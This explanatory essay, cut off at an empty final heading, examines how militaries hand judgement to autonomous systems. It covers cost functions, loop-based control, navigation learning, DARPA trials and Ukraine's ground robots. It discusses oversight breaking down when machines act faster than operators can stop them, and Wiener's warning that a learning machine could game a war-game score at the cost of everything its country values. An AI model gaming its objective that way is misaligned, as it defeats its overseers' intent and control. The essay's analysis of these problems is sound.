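# Handing Human Judgement to Autonomous Machines in Military Tasks, and What Follows

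## What does it mean to hand a judgement to a machine?

Armed forces are giving machines decisions that soldiers, medics and commanders used to make, such as which way a supply vehicle drives through a ruined town, which casualty an evacuation team collects first, and what a missile attacks. Delegation here means giving another person or a machine the authority to make a decision, within limits set beforehand. An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses its own actions based on what it senses, without a person directing each one. It may be unarmed, like a vehicle that carries stretchers. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Much military software is neither, including decision-support systems, which only recommend a target, a route or a course of action to a person, who formally decides.

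Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, describe how engines took over military movement and the delivery of fire, and how digital networks later took over much of the work of collecting and passing on information. Machine learning, software that finds patterns in large collections of examples, is now taking over part of the work of interpreting that information. That leaves judgement, which means deciding what to do when the facts are uncertain, the aims conflict and no rule settles the matter.

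### Crossing a street

A lieutenant leading a platoon of about thirty soldiers through a town needs to get them to a building across a street that an enemy gunner may be watching. *Urban Combat Skills*, a chapter from an older US Army training manual, describes streets, alleys and parks as "natural kill zones" and tells soldiers to avoid them. Soldiers who have to cross should look first, choose their next covered position, hide behind smoke and run the shortest line between buildings. The chapter adds that thermal sights see through smoke and that an enemy may fire into the cloud. The lieutenant therefore has to work out whether smoke would protect the platoon from the enemy on this street or draw fire.

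The lieutenant first looks at what is there: twelve metres of open road, a parked van, an open window on the third floor, and two people in a doorway. The lieutenant then has to work out what it means. The window may hide a gunner or may be open because the day is hot, and the people may be residents or lookouts. Next, the lieutenant has to settle what matters most. Under *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*, another older manual, a leader picks a route that keeps the platoon together, in communication and moving, gives it the most protection, and lets it fight back if it meets the enemy. These aims conflict because the best-protected route is often the slowest, and the conflict is worse if a wounded soldier is waiting on the far side or if covering fire might hit the people in the doorway. The lieutenant then decides whether to cross here, cross further down, wait for dark, or go round.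 Once the first soldiers are running, somebody has to know when to stop. If the lead pair draws fire, holding the others back protects them but strands the pair.

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide any decision in much the same way, into data, prediction, judgement and action. By prediction they mean using available information to fill in what is missing, which includes recognising a face as well as forecasting the weather. They use judgement more narrowly, to mean deciding what is valuable. Their scheme has no separate step for stopping, which they treat as part of the feedback from one round of action to the next. That works in theory but is awkward in practice when a machine is already in the middle of a road.

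### Judgement and calculation

The worry that computers would replace judgement with calculation is older than military AI. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s and was startled by how deeply people became involved with it. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short guide to his 1976 book of the same name, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, a computation that can eventually be programmed, from choosing, which comes from judgement and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotions. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on his work, quotes him borrowing the philosopher Hannah Arendt's verdict on the officials behind American policy in Vietnam, who "did not judge; they calculated". It also quotes his objection that even if computers reached correct decisions in some legal and psychiatric cases, as he allowed they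 might, they would do so on "bases no human being should be willing to accept". Because this objection concerns what people ought to hand over, tests of accuracy cannot settle it.

In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for Scientific American, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes judgement from "reckoning", his term for what AI systems do when they manipulate the representations they receive as input. Judgement, he argues, requires an orientation to the world behind the input, and something at stake in getting it right. If he saw a coffee cup leap two inches into the air, he would doubt his eyes. A soldier who distrusts a clear camera image because the market is empty at noon does something similar. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell holds that, as Smith concluded in 2019, no approach to AI has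 yet begun to deal with what building judgement would involve.

Smith's standard is very high, though. He credits people with judgement "at their best", and a lieutenant who has not slept for two days is not at their best. An army choosing between that lieutenant and a machine needs to know how often each makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are, which is a separate question from whether the machine cares about the world. The essay also doesn't offer a test for telling which tasks need judgement and which can be left to reckoning.

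Economists have a thinner but more usable definition of judgement. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, start from the textbook account of choice under uncertainty, in which a person picks the action x with the highest expected payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the true state of the world. Prediction improves the person's estimate of θ. Judgement means working out u, that is, how good or bad each action would be in each state. Textbooks take u as given, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that somebody has to work it out, which takes time and effort.

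Their simplest case has two possible states of the world, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. A safe action pays the same amount whatever happens. A risky action pays either a high amount R or a low amount r, and a person who has not yet thought the matter through gives the high payoff the same probability, v, in both states. On average, the risky action is then worth the same amount, E, in either state:

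E = vR + (1 − v)r.

Weighting the two states by their probabilities gives μE + (1 − μ)E, which equals E whatever the value of μ. So even a perfect forecast of the state does not help someone who has not worked out what each state would mean for them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking a detour around the street carries a penalty of 1 and crossing in front of a gunner carries a penalty of 50. Crossing is better only if the chance of a gunner is below 1 in 50, or 2%. If the chance is 5%, according to a sensor, the platoon takes the detour. Now suppose a soldier is bleeding on the far side, so the penalty for the delay rises to 10. The threshold rises to 20%, and the platoon crosses at the same 5%. The decision changes because the lieutenant's view of what matters has changed, while the forecast has not. Engineers call this kind of formula a cost function. It uses values that somebody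 has to supply to combine an option's good and bad features into one number, so that a machine can choose the option with the lowest.

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) conclude that reliance on AI makes people more important in war, because good data and clear judgement become more valuable as machines make prediction easier. Their earlier essay sorts military tasks by the quality of the data and the difficulty of the judgement. They expect full automation where data are plentiful and the aim is clear, as in logistics. They expect people and machines to share the job where data are plentiful but the judgement is hard, as in intelligence work. They see danger where the aim is clear but the data are poor, because a machine may fire on civilians or its own side. They leave tasks with poor data and hard judgement, such as strategy and command, to people. The street, though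 a much smaller setting, also belongs in this group. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, comes to a similar view of strategic warning, arguing that enemies spoof and corrupt the data and that AI "cannot be relied on for judgment".

A serious counterargument is that judgement is only prediction plus preferences, and that a machine can learn both. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that an AI could not infer what a person values, outside rudimentary experiments in closed settings. But researchers had been working on this since at least 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published methods for inferring from behaviour the payoffs that would explain it. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of short clips of a simulated robot, fitted a payoff function to their answers, and taught the robot to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons,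 without anyone writing down what a good backflip is. AI companies later trained chatbots in much the same way. On this view, a system that has been shown enough good lieutenants at enough streets will predict what a good lieutenant would do at the next one.

Behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences, as Ng and Russell themselves pointed out. A lieutenant who takes the detour may put a very high value on soldiers' lives, or may just think a gunner is likely, and the record of the detour looks the same either way. Asking people directly helps, but they answer about the cases in front of them. Feedback is also limited, because a platoon that takes the detour never finds out whether the gunner was there. And Goldfarb and Lindsay expect an intelligent enemy to change the problem as soon as a machine becomes good at solving it. So the learning view looks right for decisions that recur often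 and show their results quickly, but much less secure for the lieutenant's decision about the street. This is a difference of degree, and it will shift as the machines improve. Equating AI with prediction is already less accurate than it was in 2020, before language models could draft plans and compare options in ordinary prose.

### Judgement made in advance

A vehicle that crosses a street by itself still acts on judgements that people made earlier, without having seen that street. Somebody labelled thousands of photographs so that software could learn to tell a rifle from a broom, and decided what to call the blurred ones. An engineer wrote the cost function and chose how much delay to accept to avoid one second in the open. A commander drew the area in which the vehicle may move and set the time by which it must return.

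Goldfarb and Lindsay call such judgement "prespecified". If people can define precisely when a machine should take each action, one judgement covers many cases, and decisions tend to move to the top of the organisation. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, finds value-laden choices throughout this process, in programming, labelling and every later round of refinement. The history of bombing shows that the shift can be gradual. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, traces it from the mechanical bombsight of the Second World War, through laser-guided bombs and bombs that fly to typed-in coordinates, to software that recognises targets. With the newest systems, the operator defines a class of targets and an area, and the machine finds the individual object.

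Orders to human subordinates are also judgements made in advance. A captain who tells a lieutenant to take a building by noon has not seen the street either. But the lieutenant can notice that the order no longer fits and call back to say so. Smith illustrates the lack of this ability with a child left in charge who lets a catastrophe happen and then protests, "But I did everything you said!" He comments that "Not everything that is important can be said." A machine calls back only in situations where someone has programmed it to do so.

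People may also delegate more than they should. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) showed that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved the result.

How much judgement shifts, and how much earlier it is made, depends on how people control the machine. Suppose the platoon first sends across an unarmed robot vehicle carrying ammunition and water. A soldier can steer it by remote control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. With a human on the loop, a person can watch the machine and stop it. With a human out of the loop, a person can do neither.

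| Arrangement | Who decides to cross | Who can stop it | What people settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A soldier, steering by video | The same soldier, while the radio link holds | Little beyond the top speed and what the vehicle does if the link fails |
| Human in the loop | The vehicle proposes a place and a moment; a soldier approves | The soldier, by refusing | How the vehicle ranks crossings, and what it shows the soldier |
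| Human on the loop | The vehicle | A soldier who notices in time | All of that, plus the risk at which the vehicle goes without asking |
| Human out of the loop | The vehicle | Nobody; it halts only under conditions its designers foresaw | Everything, including when to give up |

In each successive row of the table, the people making the judgement are further from the street, decide earlier and know less about the situation there. The human control in the second row can also be weaker than it looks. Bode warns that a person in the loop may be "ornamental rather than meaningful", partly because of automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when the available evidence shows it is wrong.

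### Levels of autonomy

Engineers have been trying since the 1950s to work out which tasks should go to people and which to machines. In 1951 a team under the American psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what each did better. Machines were better at speed, smooth force, repetition, computation and doing several things at once. People were better at perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases to general rules and exercising judgement. Bode finds the same thinking in a British defence paper of 2018, which divides the work by what people and machines are each best at. Such lists hold only while these strengths stay the same, and they have changed. Smith regards perceiving patterns, which the 1951 list assigned to people, as the undeniable strength of current AI. The lists also leave out how automation changes the person's share of the work.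 Somebody who used to drive and now watches a machine drive has the new task of staying alert while nothing happens, which people are bad at.

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank replaced the two columns with a ten-level scale, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, a person does everything. Further up, the computer offers options, then suggests one. At level five it acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person stops it in time. From level seven it acts and reports afterwards, and at the top level it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The loops in the table are essentially a short version of this scale.

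In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens pointed out that a system acquires information, analyses it, selects a decision and carries it out, and that designers can automate each function to a different degree. The robot vehicle might scan windows without help, leave a soldier to identify the people in the doorway, and drive itself once the soldier approves. If it also carries a remotely controlled machine gun, it has at least four levels of automation at once. A single number for the whole vehicle would hide the gun's level, which is the one most people want to know. For similar reasons, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon in 2012 to stop defining autonomy by levels. In the NATO volume *Autonomous Systems*, Williams and Scharre treat autonomy as a capability that a system has within an arrangement of organisations, policies and human control.

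A high level of autonomy can be sensible for a single function. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, Kahn reports, the pilot keeps both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a correction by hand makes a crash more likely. Under the Navy's flight manual, pilots should "attempt to remain out of the loop" while closely monitoring the launch, which the table would class as being on the loop. This is good evidence that a human hand on the controls does not always add safety. But the pilot hands over very little judgement here, because engineers know the physics of a catapult, the launch repeats thousands of times, and everyone on the ship wants the same result.

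### Wiener's warning

A person on the loop is useful only if they have time to act. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that people cannot count on being able to correct a machine just because people built it. Checkers programs could already beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of practice. People might in principle understand everything such a machine does, but only long after it has finished. If a machine works through its data faster than its operators can follow, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

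Wiener compared the operator's position to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disease in which the muscles are sound but the patient cannot stand up because they get no signal of where their limbs are. An operator who has an off switch but no timely information is in much the same position. The vehicle on the street, moving at five metres a second, crosses twelve metres of road in 2.4 seconds. In that time, a soldier watching a screen has to see that something is wrong, understand it and press the button.

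Wiener expected generals to train learning machines on war games, since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars. If the scoring of the game departs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. The scoring rule is a judgement people make in advance, and the machine acts too quickly for them to revise it.

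Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, applies the warning to current weapons, including ones that keep a person in the loop. The US Army's ATLAS programme aimed to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand. The machine lists objects, and a person still chooses from the list and pulls the trigger, but at a pace the machine sets.

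Wiener's point has a limit. Designers can build machines that slow down or halt without human involvement when their sensors disagree. But halting is safe for a vehicle on the pavement and close to the worst choice for one in the middle of the road, so even a rule for stopping requires judgement.

### The rules of war

When the task is an attack, it must also meet three legal requirements. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or carry out an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose means and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

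Words such as "excessive" and "feasible" have no numerical threshold, which is one reason US policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and UN negotiators have drafted similar wording. The duty to call off an attack also raises Wiener's difficulty. On the street, these rules govern the covering fire but not the lieutenant's decision whether to cross.

### Why armed forces delegate anyway

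Remote control needs a radio link, which an enemy can jam. If a drone loses contact with its operator just short of its destination, it must either complete its task without human control or fail. Bode cites reports that Ukrainian forces use loitering munitions (drones that circle in search of something to attack) that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. The need for speed also pushes militaries toward autonomy. A crew that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that does not, and some incoming missiles arrive too quickly for people to discuss a response.

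Soldiers would probably name danger to troops as the first reason to hand judgement to machines. In its Project Convergence exercises, the US Army presents teams of people and machines as a way for soldiers to "offload risk". Sending a robot across the street ahead of the platoon is a clear example. Another reason is that militaries have too few people. Japan and Britain both struggle to recruit and keep soldiers, Bode notes, while sensors produce more data than any staff can read. Kahn adds that those who remain are under strain, and could focus on larger choices if machines handled the technical detail.

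These reasons support different amounts of delegation. Danger is a reason to keep people off the street, which remote control already does. A shortage of people is a reason to let one soldier supervise several vehicles. Remote control does not allow that, but having a person on the loop may be enough. Only jamming and speed are arguments against requiring human approval. A designer can address both in the supply vehicle with software that finishes the crossing when the link drops, but the same software on a weapon would finish the attack.

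## How does a machine choose its way through a hostile city or a disaster zone?

Several times a second, an unmanned ground vehicle that steers itself measures its surroundings, works out where it is, updates a map, rates how difficult or risky each patch of ground is to cross, picks a path and moves a little way along it. Most of the judgement is in the rating. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes mapping, rating and planning as the dominant approach for both wheeled and legged robots, partly because engineers can inspect each stage and add safety limits to it.

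### From sensors to steering

The main sensor on a supply vehicle like the one on the lieutenant's street is usually a lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times the echoes to measure the distance to objects. Cameras add colour and texture, so that software can tell grass from gravel. Classifying the pictures can be slow. *Robot navigation from human demonstration* (Wigness, Rogers and Navarro-Serment, 2022) describes tests led by the US Army Research Laboratory in which the first software classified about one picture every two seconds. A vehicle moving at five metres a second would cover ten metres between pictures, most of the width of the street. A later version of the software classified about two pictures a second.

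The vehicle also needs to know its own position. Satellite navigation can provide this, but an enemy can jam the signal and walls block it. The Army researchers saw errors of two or three metres near buildings. So the vehicle also estimates how far it has moved by tracking its wheels' rotation and lining up each laser scan with the one before. Small errors in these estimates add up, but when the vehicle returns to a place it has already mapped, the software can correct the whole track. Engineers call this simultaneous localisation and mapping, because finding a position and building a map depend on each other and have to be done together.

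The map is a grid, which Triest and colleagues centre on the robot and make 100 metres square, with cells 40 centimetres wide. Each cell holds information such as the height and slope of the ground and what the cameras suggest is there. Many cells are blank because objects such as parked vans hide what is behind them. To fill the blanks, the researchers record a drive and train a neural network to predict, from the robot's map at one moment, the fuller map it had after driving past. This training doesn't require anyone to label photographs. The filled-in ground is still a guess, though, and on a street the ground behind a van may matter most.

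Software then gives each cell a penalty and a speed limit. The simplest method calculates the penalty from slope and roughness, and its well-known flaw is that it treats tall grass as a wall. The planner simulates many steering sequences and adds up the penalties of the cells along each path, plus another for ending far from the goal. It favours the paths with the lowest totals and in effect rules out any that break a speed limit. The machine follows the first fraction of the chosen path, takes new measurements, and repeats the cycle.

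A drone goes through much the same cycle. It needs a fully three-dimensional map because it can fly over or under things, but it doesn't have to avoid mud. Small drones have less computing power on board, so they often depend more on a pilot.

### From a battalion's order to a turning wheel

*4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002) sets out a reference architecture, a standard plan for organising the software of military unmanned vehicles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it for an Army programme of experimental vehicles. The architecture copies the army's chain of command. Each level takes a task from the level above, breaks it into smaller tasks and hands those down, and each has its own map, planning horizon and cost functions.

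| Level | Looks ahead | Makes a new plan every | Range of map | Size of map cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battalion | 24 hours | 2 hours | 100 km | 30 m |
| Company | 5 hours | 25 minutes | 30 km | 30 m |
| Platoon | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 10 km | 30 m |
| Section (several vehicles) | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 2 km | 30 m |
| Vehicle | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 500 m | 4 m |
| Subsystem, such as driving | 5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 50 m | 40 cm |
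| Primitive (speed and steering together) | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 5 m | 4 cm |
| Servo (single motors) | 0.05 seconds | 0.005 seconds | none | none |

Albus and colleagues call these figures illustrative. The principle is that no level has to handle both a wide view and fine detail, so no computer is overloaded.

If a platoon runs short of ammunition, the battalion and company levels decide who resupplies it and when. The section level receives an order such as "conduct tactical movement to point P", with settings for aggressiveness, acceptable risk and the chance of meeting the enemy. The vehicle level turns its part of that order into commands for the driving subsystem, which has separate ones for moving stealthily, dashing and driving beside a road. The lowest levels turn these into speeds and headings, and finally into the force each motor applies.

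The lieutenant's twelve-metre street is three cells wide on the vehicle's map but would fit inside a single cell of the section's map. The crossing takes 2.4 seconds, about half the time between two vehicle-level plans. In that time the driving subsystem replans four or five times and the servo level about 480 times. Nearly all the computing during the crossing is therefore about how to cross, while higher levels, some of which use maps too coarse to show the street, decide whether to cross at all.

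In this design, a low level that can't correct an error passes it to the level above, which may change the plan. In case the radio link fails, each vehicle also carries software copies of its section, platoon and company levels, which estimate what its superiors would order. Albus and colleagues write that the cost functions at each level ensure that vehicles out of contact respect their commanders' goals and priorities. That is too confident, because the copies have only the priorities that somebody entered before the link failed.

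In this scheme, company and battalion planning may account for "the exposure of each unit's movements to enemy observation", but the architecture does not specify how much weight exposure should get.

### What an exposed metre is worth

Suppose the planner compares two routes to the platoon. Route A is 120 metres long, and an enemy could observe 60 of them. Route B is 300 metres long, with only 10 exposed. A simple cost function for a path is

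J = length + w × metres exposed to observation.

If w is 1, route A costs 180 and route B costs 310, so the vehicle takes A. If w is 5, A costs 420 and B costs 350, and the vehicle takes B. The routes tie when

120 + 60w = 300 + 10w,

which gives w = 3.6. Route B adds 180 metres and removes 50 metres of exposure, and 180 divided by 50 is 3.6. So w states how many metres of detour one exposed metre is worth.

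Someone chose w in advance, perhaps without knowing this street, and the right value depends on the task. At five metres a second the detour takes 36 seconds, which hardly matters for a delivery of drinking water but may matter a lot for a delivery of blood. At walking pace in mud, the detour takes two minutes.

The formula also treats sixty exposed metres in one stretch the same as six dashes of ten, although short dashes give a gunner less time to aim. Its result depends on knowing where the enemy is, and a careful choice of w does not correct a mistake about that. Suppose an undetected second observer can see 50 metres of route B instead of 10. The value of w at which the two routes tie then rises from 3.6 to 18. A commander who had thought hard about the value of soldiers and cargo and settled on 5 would still send the vehicle along B, although B's true total is 550 and A's is only 420.

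Still, one advantage of writing the number down is that it is easier to inspect than a tired lieutenant's feeling about a street. Two officers can argue about whether 3.6 is too low, and can check afterwards what number the vehicle used.

### Learning the price from people who drive

Real cost functions have many weights, such as those for grass, gravel, walls and slopes. John Rogers of the Army Research Laboratory told the journalist Baker that setting these weights by hand is very difficult and "hard to extend to new types of terrain". His team instead used learning from demonstration, in which a person drives the robot the way it ought to go and software infers the weights from those drives, much as Ng and Russell inferred payoffs from behaviour. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning.

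The Army version assumes that the probability of a person choosing a path is proportional to exp(−J). (Wigness and colleagues write the formula with a reward, which is −J.) A path becomes exponentially less likely as J rises, but never impossible, which allows for drivers who are not perfectly consistent. The software starts with random weights and calculates how much road, grass and so on a driver with those weights would cover on average. It compares this with what the human drivers covered. If they drove over less grass than predicted, it raises the weight of grass in J, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the predictions match what the drivers did.

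The two routes put numbers on Ng and Russell's warning that behaviour alone doesn't determine preferences. Let the cost be a × length + b × metres exposed, so that w is b divided by a. Suppose soldiers take route B three times out of four. Then the probability of B divided by the probability of A is 3, and under the exponential formula

J(A) − J(B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, so 50b − 180a ≈ 1.1.

That is one equation with two unknowns. If a is 0.01, b is about 0.058 and w is about 5.8. If a is 0.05, w is about 4.0, and the equation fits just as well. The soldiers' choices show that they give an exposed metre more weight than 3.6 metres of detour. Finding out how much more requires watching them choose between other pairs of routes. Even then, the answer assumes that the soldiers and the software agree about which metres are exposed.

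Wigness and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot three ways of driving. They scored it by the average distance between its path and one a person had driven, and compared it with an ordinary planner that only avoided obstacles.

Researchers taught a robot to keep to the edge of a road by giving it six demonstrations at a wooded crossroads. In tests there two months later, it stayed an average of 3.0 metres from the human path, compared with 4.1 metres for the ordinary planner. In a mock village it had never driven through, it did better than the ordinary planner at eight of nine sites. To teach "covert" movement, the researchers drove it close to buildings four times. They collected these drives, retrained the robot and tested it within a few hours. At the single test site, it stayed 1.4 metres from the human path, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary planner. But nobody tested whether an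 observer could spot the robot. Its maps recorded obstacles, road and grass, but not lines of sight, so a wall in full view of a gunner would have counted as good cover.

The last behaviour was avoiding danger zones, circles two to three metres in radius that stood for suspected explosives. The robot needed twelve demonstrations to learn this because it had to combine two aims. The average score is a poor guide here, since a metre or two barely changes it but matters a great deal near a mine. At one site the learned planner and the ordinary one had almost the same average, 1.68 and 1.70 metres, but in one run there the ordinary planner passed extremely close to two of the zones, while the learned one went round them.

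### When the ground differs from the demonstrations

The robot did worst at the village site where the road was narrow and had little grass beside it. It had learned to follow the edge between road and grass, and on a run where it found no grass next to the road, it left the road. In another trial, the researchers trained it from scratch with three demonstrations of road-edge driving, but it still drove into the grass until they gave it a fourth. They then added danger zones to its map. The robot planned a path straight through one because nothing in its training had penalized danger zones, and it needed two more demonstrations to learn to go around.

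Retraining the robot with these corrections takes at most thirty seconds. Rogers gives the example of a flood that changes which ground is safe. A soldier takes the controls and drives the better way once or a few times, and the robot adapts. This requires a soldier who is watching, has a working radio link and recognises the mistake before it does harm, but on a hostile street the first sign that the robot has misjudged the ground may be the loss of the vehicle.

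Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues had earlier tried a different approach, in which soldiers read the situation and the robot responded to them. In *The Combat Causal Reasoner Approach to Robotic Control* (2010), they fitted a squad with sensors for position, aim, ammunition and heart rate, and the robot chose among six set responses, such as following the machine gunner or bringing ammunition to anyone who had run out. The soldier in charge of the robot spent 10% of the mission attending to it, compared with 70% when steering it by joystick. Only five people took part in the test, some without infantry experience, and they used toy guns on an open field of 75 by 25 metres. Because the robot takes its cues from soldiers, the approach is also of little use for sending a robot ahead of them.

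Newer systems handle unfamiliar ground better because they estimate the uncertainty in their own predictions. The network that Triest and colleagues trained predicts a range of values for how hard each map cell is to cross, instead of a single value. A planner can use the average, or it can use the worse end of the range and so treat doubtful ground as bad ground. In tests on a real vehicle, combining this allowance for risk with filling in hidden terrain cut navigation errors by 80% and raised speed by 5%. People again choose how much caution to apply, and the estimates cover uncertainty about ruts and bushes but not the risk of an unseen gunner.

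### Three competitions and a cathedral

Much of this technology was developed in public competitions that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran between 2004 and 2021. In the Urban Challenge in November 2007, driverless cars had to cover about 96 kilometres on a closed air base in California in under six hours, obeying traffic law among human-driven cars and other driverless ones. Eleven teams reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon University's car, Boss, won in a little over four hours. Cars from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed. DARPA had given the teams a file of the roads and stop signs beforehand, and the course had no pedestrians.

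DARPA's Robotics Challenge, which followed the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, tested robots on disaster tasks. In June 2015, 23 robots each had an hour to drive a vehicle, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut through a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. People steered the robots over a radio link that DARPA deliberately degraded. Three robots completed all eight tasks. The winner, from the South Korean institute KAIST, took under 45 minutes. It could kneel and roll on wheels, which helped it stay upright, while many of the other robots fell over.

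In the Subterranean Challenge final in September 2021, teams of walking, rolling and flying robots searched tunnels and caves built inside a former limestone mine in Kentucky. One person supervised each team, but radio often did not reach the robots, so they had to explore on their own. Each team had an hour to find 40 objects, including dummies standing in for survivors, and scored only if it reported an object's location to within five metres. The two best teams, CERBERUS and Australia's CSIRO, found 23 each, and CERBERUS won on a tiebreak. By then robots could map an unknown, dark place with little help, but even the best teams missed 17 of the objects.

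Over the same period, fire brigades in Dortmund and Italy were testing robots in NIFTi, a four-year EU-funded research project. *Designing, developing, and deploying systems to support human–robot teams in disaster response* (Kruijff, Kruijff-Korbayová and colleagues, 2014) describes the first trial, a mock truck accident in a tunnel, in which one person steered one robot. The network was too slow, the batteries ran down and the robot blew a fuse every few minutes. When a reporter asked Dortmund's fire chief whether such robots would ever play a role in disasters, he said no, "At least not in my lifetime."

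That was in January 2011. By August the researchers had a new tracked robot, better three-dimensional mapping, a small drone and a team of people sharing the work from a command post, and they tested this system on a burning multi-storey building. The chief now expected a first deployment in the "foreseeable future". It came in July 2012, after earthquakes in northern Italy, when the team used the robots to inspect a damaged church and a cathedral, partly out of the operator's sight. Local rescuers were sceptical until they saw what information the robots could bring back. People still judged whether the buildings would stand, using the information the robots had collected.

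### Driving fast off the road

DARPA's three challenges had no enemy and did not require speed over open country. Its RACER programme addressed speed by asking research teams to make driverless vehicles cross rough ground at about the pace a human crew would manage. In the first field experiment, in the Californian desert in 2022, the vehicles made more than 40 runs of about three kilometres, at just under 32 kilometres an hour. In Texas in late 2023, two-ton vehicles with nobody aboard drove more than 240 kilometres in total through trees, bushes, slopes and creek crossings, at up to 48 kilometres an hour. DARPA also tested a twelve-ton tracked vehicle, close to the size of a robot that could carry a large gun. More recently, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, DARPA had four ground vehicles detect, track and engage simulated threats.

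### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukraine uses ground robots on a scale that no test programme has approached. Its defence ministry counted more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Nexithon Technologies' *TechUnity's AetherLink GS Gives 25+ Ground-Robot Makers One Control Layer* (2026) reports that the monthly count rose from 7,511 in January to 31,398 in October, or about a thousand a day. That page is written for investors, but its figures fit with those in The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026), which reports more than 10,000 missions in April, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, which reports more than 25,000 in August. President Zelensky has ordered at least 50,000 ground robots for 2026, and Milwaukee Independent quotes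 an official who expected contracts for 25,000 in the first half of the year, twice the total for 2025.

Supply and evacuation make up about nineteen of every twenty tasks that ground robots do in the units that use them most, according to Farr's *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026), which draws partly on Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026). In one army corps, robots handle about 80% of front-line supply, according to a battalion commander in EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026). Small Wars Journal (2025) describes robots bringing out three wounded soldiers who had been stranded near the front for more than a month. Deciding whom to evacuate first is a medical judgement, separate from the problem of how to reach them.

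Assaults are rarer, and their results are mixed. Some robots carry explosives into Russian positions and blow up there, according to the Modern War Institute. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports Ukrainian officers' claim that one remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours. By April 2026 robots had captured a Russian position. Then in the autumn Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that support tasks suit the machines better, because a small, cheap vehicle that is hard to spot has clear advantages over a crewed truck.

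The number of robots lost per mission is much harder to establish. The ministry counts only completed missions, which leaves out robots that never arrived. Wrecks litter the roads to the town of Kostyantynivka, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 alone, but Vivdych (2026) points out in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* that its General Staff's tally for the whole war since 2022 stood at 3,213 in late November. One figure may count hits and the other confirmed losses. Neither gives a loss rate per mission, and without that rate nobody can tell whether w is too low.

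Human operators still drive most of these robots remotely. RAND observed in April that the robots therefore do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, although the operator survives when the robot is destroyed. The Lowy Institute adds that each mission typically needs a team of soldiers to supervise and support it.

This began to change in the second half of 2026. Soldiers of one Ukrainian regiment scanned a route with a laser, built a three-dimensional map of it, and had a robot drive almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, while the crew watched for mines and drones, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*. The manufacturer Tencore sells a module that lets a robot continue along its route or return to base if jamming or terrain cuts the radio link, according to InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему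 наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026). Robots using the module drove a 17-hour front-line route. Tencore presents this as the first such operation in the world, though in an earlier interview it had said only "maybe", according to Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*. If a company can still advertise this as new in December, people must have steered the great majority of the 203,000 missions.

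### What a route planner leaves out

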